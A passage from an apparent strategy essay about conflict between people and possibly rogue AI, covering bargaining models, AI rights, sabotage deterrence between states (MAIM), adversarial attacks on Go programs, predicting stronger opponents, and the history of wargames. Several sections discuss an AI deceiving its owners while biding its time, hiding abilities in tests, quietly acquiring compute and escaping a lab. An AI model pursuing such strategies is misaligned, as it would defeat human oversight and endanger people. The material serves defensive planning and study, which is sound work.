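If trade adds 3,000 to each side's result from peace in the matrix, peace is worth 6,000 and a surprise attack only 5,000. Each side then prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of the other attacking is below half. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual attack also remains stable. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Both sides also have to gain enough from the trade. If it adds 3,000 for people but only 1,000 for the AI, the AI still gains by attacking,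 and people who work this out will attack too.

What people could sell to an AGI is therefore central to the proposal. Economists usually explain trade between unequal partners by the principle of comparative advantage. Even an AI that did everything better than people could gain by leaving them the tasks in which its lead was smallest. But the principle does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would gain more from trading with them than from taking the land and energy they use.

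Property rights would also change the balance of power. An AI that could own a business and invest its profits might lawfully become much stronger. In the two-round example, a change of this kind rules out a bargain if it happens fast enough. People would have to choose between allowing this growth and limiting the rights that were supposed to keep the AI peaceful. Either side might also doubt that the law would last, since a later legislature could repeal the rights and a sufficiently powerful AI could ignore the courts. Salib and Goldstein rely on continuing gains from trade to keep both sides in the arrangement, so the arrangement would be weakest when one side no longer needed the other.

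Some experts object that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already resolve conflicts between rights and could weigh an AI's rights against human safety. It concedes that shutting down an AI without rights may involve less paperwork, but argues that an AI would have less reason to cooperate with people who could delete it at will. But a court hearing takes time, and a hostile AI could use the delay. Any workable version of this system would need an emergency power to shut an AI down first and hold the hearing afterwards, and the more widely officials could use that power, the less the right would reassure the AI.

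*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that an AI should have irrevocable rights to own its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and the computers it needs to exist. These rights would also protect AIs from one another, so AIs would have a reason to support them even if they had little to fear from people. The paper leaves open which systems would qualify and how to count an agent that can copy itself. These questions affect safety as well as fairness, because if every copy had its own claim to computers, an AI could increase its lawful share of the world's computing power by making more copies.

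### Deterrence by sabotage

States could face the same shift in power if a rival's AI project succeeded. In the two-round example, if the rival's chance of winning a war rises to 95 per cent, the other state can expect only 0.04 of the second pot. If sabotage keeps the rival's chance at 30 per cent, that state can expect at least 0.56. Sabotage is then worthwhile at any cost below 0.52, provided that it works and the rival does not retaliate. If it has only an even chance of working, that limit falls to 0.26.

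In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this incentive. A state would feel threatened if a rival built superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, whether or not the rival kept control of it. Each state would therefore sabotage another's attempt before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

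Their ladder of escalation starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, then missile strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They argue that a state could not escape these attacks by putting its computers underground. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

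Hendrycks and colleagues think states must work to keep the system stable. They want states to make the escalation ladder known, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a wider war, and to build data centres away from cities. States should also stop chip smuggling and open their AI projects to inspection, so that rivals can tell an ordinary AI service from an attempt at superintelligence. They intend the stalemate to gain time for these arrangements rather than to last for decades.

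Schelling's rule that a threat must be tied to visible acts is hard to apply to AI. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but training a dangerous AI may look much like training a harmless one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. This helps a state secretly delay a rival but not deter it, because engineers who blame a failure on bad luck will try again.

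*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and two RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, who have written about the risks of preventive attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) views mutual deterrence more favourably because it would slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But it warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States could then threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

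*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the comparison with nuclear weapons. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the loss if it does not, and I the loss from striking in either case. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if π is one half, and more than 910 if π is one tenth. The threshold also rises with D, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the size of a possible disaster has no such effect, because a state that waits does not reduce the chance of a disaster, which its rival may cause anyway.

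An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian policy institute, concludes that each state would rather launch an unsafe AGI than let the other launch first. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this argument leaves out the penalty of sabotage, because a state that raced would lose its project. Their reply depends on whether one state can stop another in time. If it can, a state can wait without giving up, and it has much less incentive to launch first.

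In a chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would let one state safely attack another that has nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the enemy could smuggle bombs in. North Korea has a tiny economy and a smaller population than South Korea, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

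In Fearon's earlier model, nuclear weapons keep d, the share of the pot that war would destroy, very high even if AGI changes p, the probability that one side wins. When d is 90 per cent, the bargaining range is 0.9 wide. He concludes that being first to AGI would not bring the sudden military advantage that could justify a preventive attack or an all-out race. He is more worried about small groups using AGI to make biological weapons or to spread distrust. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. His reassurance does not extend to them, because an AI that has no cities need not fear the destruction of cities in the way a government does.

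Leaders may also act on a mistaken belief. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a rival's first strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the rival's strike was technically impossible. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long, uncertain approach to AGI, in which states misjudge each other. Faster and more open development could therefore be safer, in her view. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies that haste is already leading developers to neglect safety. Kreps is mainly describing a lack of reliable information and Brundage a loss of control, so both dangers could be present at once, and a measure that reduced one might increase the other.

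*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, both countries' economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Mutual sabotage is a bad outcome that both countries would like to escape in this model, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a threat that keeps the peace. Root then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry more unstable.

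Repeated play often helps players cooperate, because they can punish a cheat in the next round, but punishment fails if the cheat gains a lead that nobody can reverse. Root finds conditions for cooperation between the United States and China only after adding dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AI to others. The games show which assumptions produce which outcome, but they cannot show that American and Chinese leaders value the outcomes as Root supposes.

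Other RAND researchers would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter an enemy's AI weapons, without trying to win the race or stop it. In the two-round example, such measures limit how far p₂ can rise. They may be easier to maintain than deterrence by sabotage because they don't require a state to detect a secret project at the right moment.

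### Objections to the picture of a war

In the bargaining model, people can also lose without a war. Suppose that in the six-round example the AI always offers people the least they will accept. Their share of the total is 0.96 in the first round, then 0.80, 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and finally 0.16. Each bargain is at least as good for them as fighting would be at the time, so they never have a reason to start a war.

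Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loss of control, in which society hands more and more decisions to automated systems until it cannot do without them. Companies might adopt the systems to save money, and governments to keep up with other governments, so the process does not require the patient deception that Ruthenis expects from an AGI. Defences against an attack would do little to prevent it, since there might never be an attack.

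If the pot grew tenfold over the six rounds, people's final share of 0.16 would be worth more than everything they had at the start. But they would depend on systems they no longer controlled, and their share could shrink further if they later lost bargaining power. Someone who thinks this is the most likely future will care less about deterrence than about who owns AI systems and which decisions people keep for themselves.

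People and AIs could also be on the same side, since several companies and governments are building AI systems and some of those systems might help people against other AI systems. An AI that intended to betray its owners might still work for them for years while it waited for an opportunity. The outcome would then depend on how much computing power and money each coalition had, and on whether the AIs could coordinate with each other better than with people. Saklakov leaves such cases to future work because they are much harder to model. More participants would make a single decisive attack less likely, but would also make it harder to reach a settlement that everyone kept.

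The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an opponent more completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control, and they expect its wider effects to take decades. Fearon gives a reason to expect delay even if AI becomes very capable. A brilliant weapon design still has to be funded and manufactured, and soldiers have to be trained to use the weapon, and people disagree and make mistakes along the way. If that is right, power will shift slowly enough for people to adjust, and most safety work will resemble the regulation of other technologies. The argument is weaker for harm that an AI could do through computer networks alone, because that would require few factories and little retraining.

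Other sceptics accept that AI could be dangerous but doubt that anyone could negotiate with it. Like a storm, an AI might do enormous damage without weighing offers or threats. Fearon's model would then not apply to its behaviour, and planners would do better to study accidents and disasters than wars.

At the opposite extreme, an AI might understand every offer but have no need to accept any. Suppose it had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of what was at stake. A bargaining range would still exist, but it would leave people with between 1 and 2 per cent. Goldstein excludes such systems by limiting his argument to AIs of roughly human power. But his reasons for fearing a sudden shift in power suggest that an AI might not stay within that limit for long. People would have to make any bargain while the AI still needed one. Once it no longer did, they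 would depend on what it wanted and on whatever protections still worked.

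## Can the moves of a more capable opponent be predicted?

In the invented defence game, people could reason backward because the AI had only two moves and they knew both. An AI more capable than the people planning against it might find a move they had not listed. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A person who plays the AI in a wargame faces the same limit.

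*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Vinge's account but draws a more hopeful lesson from it. People who face a more capable agent may be unsure what it will do but still fairly sure that it will succeed, a state the entry calls Vingean uncertainty.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Arbital's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted each move. They did know that it would try to win and was good at it. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that someone could work through the program's calculations on paper. That is true, but it would mean running Deep Blue too slowly to help an opponent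 during a game.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in two essays in 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, he imagines playing a stronger opponent. He cannot predict the opponent's moves, but he expects to lose, and he becomes more confident of this the more a move surprises him.

A forecast of a game's result doesn't necessarily follow from forecasts of its moves. Arbital explains why with a thought experiment in which a spectator writes down, before each turn, how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about the next move of both programs, yet he should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to do much worse, because his probabilities partly measure his own ignorance. Suppose that on every turn he gives a 2 per cent chance to some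 ruinous move because he can't tell that it is ruinous. Deep Blue calculates that the move loses and avoids it, but RandomBlue has about a 55 per cent chance of playing at least one such move in 40 turns.

Surprising moves alone are weak evidence that an opponent is more capable. One of Yudkowsky's readers points out that an opponent who moves at random is also surprising, but loses. Suppose planners think it 80 per cent likely that an AI is more capable than they are, and then see it do something strange. If a less capable system would be five times as likely to do something that strange, their estimate should fall to about 44 per cent. A chess player can find out whether an opponent is stronger by looking up past results, but planners who see an AI do something baffling may have no way to tell a brilliant move from a malfunction.

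In the companion essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city. One commenter replies that this is unremarkable, since a thermostat set to 20°C allows the same kind of prediction. But that prediction fails on a day too cold for the boiler, however well the thermostat works. Predicting that an agent will succeed therefore also requires knowing how strong it is compared with the obstacles it faces.

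Chess ratings make that comparison exact. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above her opponent has an expected score of

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula contains no moves at all, but it does need ratings, which come from many earlier games under the same rules. Nobody has such a rating for an AI in a contest with humanity.

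A single Elo rating also hides how a player's skill varies between positions. A character in a story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) describes the gap between two players as many small differences in skill across different positions, most of them favoring the same player. The Elo formula works well when this is true.

### What Go and chess have shown

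In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and its own model of human play gave a person about one chance in 10,000 of choosing it. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Anyone who knew AlphaGo was stronger could have taken the strange move as bad news for Lee. But before the match Lee and many other professionals had expected him to win easily. They had misjudged who was stronger, so they could not have predicted the outcome either. The weaker side can also surprise the stronger one. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo's model had rated about as improbable as the program's own move 37.

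AlphaGo and Lee started level, whereas a rogue AI would probably start with far less than people have. Odds chess, in which the stronger player begins without one of its pieces, is a better test of how far skill can make up for a weaker start. Volunteers on the open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero have adapted it for such games. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results of two matches against grandmasters, and *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) gives those of a third. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the engine's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers 31 slow games against players ranging from club strength to international master. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026)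 describes a prize offered to the first strong player who could beat the engine over 30 consecutive games when it gave up its queen for a knight.

| Opponent | Engine starts without | Speed | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
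| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Jerusalem players, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Between their matches, the developers replaced the engine's general-purpose network with one trained for odds games, and the engine went from clearly losing the first match to clearly winning the second. An estimate of the value of an extra knight made in March would have been badly wrong by December.

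Time also made a large difference. At rook odds, the engine performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz games against some of the world's best, but like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. By the Elo formula, a player with that large a rating advantage would be expected to score about 97 per cent. The engine clearly did worse in the slow games, but the exact gap is doubtful because the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings, and the engine itself moved at blitz speed. In another slow match, at knight odds, grandmaster Joel Benjamin led by four points to three with one game left, according to a report that Blass (2025) quotes on the forum TalkChess. Even with more time, though, an extra rook did not guarantee a win. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, and some players lost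 with 90 to 92 per cent.

Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that the engine does worse in these games if it searches too deeply. A deeper search shows more clearly that every move loses against perfect defence, and the engine then picks whichever move would hold out longest against another engine. The developers therefore limited the search to 20,000 positions a move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds, roughly as far as they expected a strong human to see. Within that limit, the engine picks moves that people tend to answer wrongly.

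Planners who compare forces on paper could make the same mistake as a deep search, concluding that an AI with few resources has no chance because competent defenders would beat it. The actual defenders might be less competent. On the other hand, players in the 2026 challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine usually allowed a repetition of moves when it was far behind. Drawing didn't help them win the prize, but people who only need to survive could accept a stalemate if the opponent offered one.

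### A weakness nobody had noticed

Experiments on Go programs correct the impression from the odds games that skill decides almost everything. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program against a frozen copy of it. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.

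The attacker got the Go program KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo can beat any human. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often was corrected only one move before the capture.

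The attacker, which won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, lost to human amateurs. By the Elo formula, that score would put it about 600 points above KataGo, which is itself rated far above those amateurs. No set of ratings can describe all three results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs and the amateurs beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

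The weakness was hard to remove even once it was known. KataGo's developers added ring positions to a small share of its training games, and the original attacker soon won almost nothing, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was to continue the developers' own method for longer. The strongest version from May 2024 still lost 56 per cent of games to a new ring attack while searching 65,536 positions a move. The second was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 per cent of games at a lower level of search. The third was to use a different type of network, which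 didn't remove the weakness either. More search helped in some cases, so the defences gave partial protection.

These results give some support to Ahrenbach's hope that people could exploit weaknesses in an AI, including unintended ones. But the Go researchers could practise for as long as they liked on a copy that never changed. If a rogue AI escaped from a known laboratory, people might have a copy of it, but they could not be sure that the escaped AI had stayed the same or that a trick would work the first time. An AI could also use this kind of attack against people. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until just before it lost, and people may also have blind spots that an AI could find by practising on them.

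### From the board to the world

In chess, both players know every legal move. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. Outside games, nobody can list every possible move. An AI might find a fault in software that the developers thought was secure, or persuade an employee to break a rule. The lack of fixed rules makes an AI's actions harder to predict than a chess program's, but it also gives people more ways to respond, such as cutting off the electricity.

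Hidden information can hinder both sides. In poker, the best player loses many hands because she can't see the other players' cards, and an AI would have to guess at secret defences and at how officials will behave. But people may not see the AI at all. The defenders have a clearer advantage when the AI has to act physically, because that takes time. A chess piece reaches its square at once, but a factory takes months to build and an experiment takes as long as the cells need to grow. Better planning would save some of that time by avoiding failed attempts, but not all of it. Such delays would protect people much less against attacks over computer networks.

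The hardest of these questions is how much resources matter. The chess engine Leela can win without a rook, but no player can win with only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Somewhere between those two positions, skill stops making up for missing material. Chess players can find that point by playing thousands of games, but nobody knows where it lies for an AI that starts with some stolen computing time and money against people who own nearly everything else.

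Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty can disappear in a simple, closed game. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against any opponent, no matter how intelligent. Engineers can sometimes make part of the world more like such a game. If a machine can only open or close a valve, and a mechanical stop prevents dangerous settings, a clever controller has little room to use its intelligence. This works only as long as the engineers are right that the controller has no other way to act.

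### Copying the opponent's strategy

People might not need to predict a capable AI if they had capable AI systems of their own. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain symmetrical games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy misaligned AI uses to gain lasting influence, a group of people with equal resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. Suppose the AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent. If the AI finds a way to double its wealth, people do the same, and its share stays at 1 per cent.

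Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation and discusses many ways it could fail. People can use the AI's strategies only if they have equally capable helpers that really work for them, so the assumption takes for granted much of what AI safety researchers are trying to achieve. People also need food, air and a tolerable climate, which some strategies that suit a machine would destroy.

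Critics focus most on attack. If one side can eliminate the other with a first strike, the ability to copy that strike afterwards is worthless. The two sides may also have very different reasons to strike first, even if they have access to the same weapons. Suppose an AI has 1 per cent of resources, and an attack would give it a 20 per cent chance of taking everything and an 80 per cent chance of losing everything. Its expected share is 1 per cent if it grows peacefully and 20 per cent if it attacks. People with the other 99 per cent would gain at most one percentage point by striking first, and they could do so only if they knew that the AI existed and where it was.

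The assumption is more plausible where strikes are unlikely to succeed and both sides can see each other. Rival states often meet these conditions better than people and a hidden AI do. A state that falls slightly behind can buy, copy or steal much of its rival's technology. For people facing a rogue AI, the assumption suggests keeping trustworthy AI systems nearly as capable as the most capable ones and making a decisive first strike harder.

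### Does anyone need to describe the path?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the chess argument to superintelligence. They argue that if anyone builds it with anything like present methods, people will lose control and die, and that one can know this without knowing how it would happen. The book includes a detailed story of an AI takeover, but they offer it as an illustration. They think a real superintelligence would use better methods, which they could no more predict than an Aztec soldier watching Spanish ships arrive could have worked out what a gun does.

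Sceptics want to see how an AI could win before they believe that it could. If the explanation is set out in steps, other people can check each one against what is known about biology, power supplies or armies. Without steps, any objection can be answered by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), examines whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers found that killing everyone by any of these means would be extremely difficult, but they could not rule it out. An AI would also have to keep itself running without human maintenance. The study is about extinction, which is harder to achieve than taking control.

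Some invented figures show what each side has right. Suppose a plan needs ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The whole plan then has only an 11 per cent chance of working, and a sceptic will find it far-fetched. But if there are 20 such plans that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to have many plans, so refuting one of them proves little. Now suppose that every plan also depends on the AI getting enough computing power without anyone noticing, and that this has a 30 per cent chance. The chance that at least one plan works then can't exceed 30 per cent, however many plans there are.

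People can reasonably doubt a disaster that nobody can describe in full and still prepare for it. Asking how the disaster could happen is also useful, because people who write out several paths to it can see which steps recur, and those are the steps worth blocking.

The comparison with chess is also weaker support than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. A spectator is confident that Deep Blue will win because it has a record in the same game, with equal forces and a known goal. Their forecast that an AI would defeat humanity assumes that the AI is in conflict with people, that its lead in ability is large enough to outweigh its lack of resources, and that the contest rewards ability enough. If all three assumptions hold, it is a weak objection that no one can say how the AI would win, but most serious critics doubt at least one of them.

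### Planning without knowing the moves

Planners can predict some of a more capable opponent's aims without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. People who found superconducting cables in it could still infer that it moved electricity efficiently. Similarly, an AI with almost any long-term goal would find it useful to keep running, to gain money and computing power, and to stop people from interfering. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It is a claim about what would help an AI and doesn't prove that every system will act on it.

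To pursue those aims, a large AI model has to run on suitable chips, which need electricity and cooling, and more copies need more of all three. Someone has to own the chips, rent them out or fail to notice that somebody else is using them. Investigators can look for unexplained computing loads and payments even if they don't know what the AI intends to do next.

Physical limits also hold for every opponent, but they rule out methods more often than results. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried a trillion trillion values a second would need around 10^45 years to go through them all, and no amount of ingenuity would make such a search practical. An attacker would instead steal the key, look for a fault in the program that uses it or deceive the person who holds it, so defenders can concentrate on those three routes.

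Security specialists already plan against human attackers whose moves they can't foresee. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND sort attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states on their highest-priority operations, and describe the protection that each class calls for. A defender chooses which class to withstand before considering which methods it might use. Planners could place an AI system on a similar scale by testing what it can do. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly aims to work out which mental abilities would lead to which real-world ones, and it warns that some problems must be solved before a system reaches the relevant level of ability. This approach could fail if an AI hides its abilities during a test or is more capable than the top class on the scale.

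The last step is to choose what to protect, as Ahrenbach recommends. The best candidates are things that many plans would need or that people could not replace. Data centres and the stored weights of capable models belong on the list because an AI could use them to grow. So do the laboratories and suppliers that can make dangerous organisms, and the command systems of nuclear weapons. People would also need electricity, food and a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the network under attack. Defenders can't protect all of this against the strongest attacker, but even without guessing the opponent's first move, they can keep offline copies and spare parts and require two people to approve the most dangerous actions.

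## How have wargames and scenarios served strategists in the past?

For two centuries, military officers have used games to prepare for opponents whose moves they cannot foresee. Companies later adopted written scenarios for much the same purpose. Both methods have famous successes, though some of these look less impressive once historians check the details.

### From Kriegsspiel to scenarios

Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century played Kriegsspiel, a game in which two sides gave orders to troops on a map and an umpire worked out the results with dice and tables. In *25 Years of Wargaming at ICT*, Hill (2025) credits it with bringing probability, modelled terrain and real-time decisions into military simulation. Unlike a chess player, a commander could give a sensible order and still see it fail. Some later umpires ruled from experience instead of using the tables, which made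 the games quicker but left more to one person's judgement.

In the 1950s, researchers at RAND adapted the wargame to politics by having players represent governments instead of regiments. The odds that a foreign ministry would back down couldn't be looked up in a table, so a control team decided what followed from each move. A participant in such crisis games in the early 1960s described them to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. American officials, sometimes joined by officials from other NATO countries, read a story leading up to a drastic decision, usually over Berlin, and then played it out in red and blue teams. The organisers of an early game planned to study the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers, because they expected a war in Europe to turn nuclear quickly. But in game after game very little happened there, because the players hardly ever came close to using nuclear weapons.

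Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, made the written scenario a tool in its own right. He traced step by step how a crisis might lead to nuclear war, which let analysts examine a chain of events without assembling players. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) notes that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar practice in France at the same time. The Americans came to attach probabilities to their scenarios, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen.

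### American games against Japan

Between the world wars, officers studying at the US Naval War College played many wargames with Japan as the enemy. The first games after 1918 replayed old battles or set the Americans against the British navy. Later ones followed War Plan Orange, the Navy's plan for defeating Japan. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the rules drew on the latest estimates of what each side's forces could do, and many students had never before thought about what aircraft or submarines would change. The teachers used the games to question the Navy's assumptions about a Pacific campaign and to press for aircraft carriers and forces that could land on a hostile shore.

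Accounts differ on how much the games mattered. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that they contributed enormously, and perhaps decisively, to the Navy's change from a battleship fleet to a carrier fleet. The Hoover essay describes a less direct influence. It says that the Navy's leaders in Washington often dismissed the games, and that the games mattered mainly because the students who played them went on to plan and fight the war.

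Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, told students at the Naval War College in Newport in 1960 that so many people had already fought the war in games there, in so many ways, "that nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Nimitz made an exception for the kamikaze attacks, according to the historian Craig Symonds in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*.

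Nimitz seems to have valued wargames for making officers think about events before they happened, though people often quote him as if he had praised the games for predicting events. A large number of games will cover most events by chance. If a certain kind of event has a 5 per cent chance of turning up in any one game, the chance that it turns up at least once in 100 games is above 99 per cent. Officers who had played all 100 still wouldn't know which events to expect, but they would have thought about each of them before.

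### Japan's game before Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway, Japanese commanders rehearsed the operation aboard the battleship Yamato. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, chief of staff to the fleet's commander, ran the game and was its chief umpire. In the usual account, the player commanding the American forces sent bombers from Midway island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, so that only Kaga sank, and even Kaga reappeared in a later game about the next operation. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both ships and a third carrier, Soryu, on the first day.

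The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway* has a stronger version, in which the American player did exactly what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it impossible. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the curator Rob Doane gives reasons for doubt. No records of the game survive, and the story about the dice comes from a single witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who led Akagi's air group and co-wrote a 1951 book for Japanese readers angry with their wartime leaders. Fuchida was wrong about other things, such as his claim that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived. Official records place them in their hangars. A HistoryNet review of *Shattered Sword*, the 2005 history of the battle by Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, calls Fuchida's version utterly refuted.

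Ugaki may also have been right to overrule the dice. Heavy bombers from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers in June, but every bomb missed, and it was dive bombers that did the damage. Doane thinks the ruling was sound because high-altitude bombing worked so badly against moving ships. Parshall and Tully still call the game "four days of scripted silliness", and Fuchida wrote that Ugaki often set aside the umpires' rulings so that every stage of the plan succeeded. An umpire can reject an improbable result and still ask what the fleet would do if it lost two carriers in some other way.

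### Vietnam in 1964

The Pentagon ran its Sigma games on Vietnam from 1962 to 1967. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* covers a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players and two moves. According to the Hoover Institution, the blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam, red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and yellow represented China. A second game that year left out the Chinese team. People judged the results without fixed rules, a method called free adjudication.

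*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found that the games in the series followed much the same course. The American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, its opponents kept fighting, and the war dragged on while American public opinion became a problem. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a game in which General Earle Wheeler, one of America's most senior officers, led the North Vietnamese team. Wheeler's team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was worse off than before.

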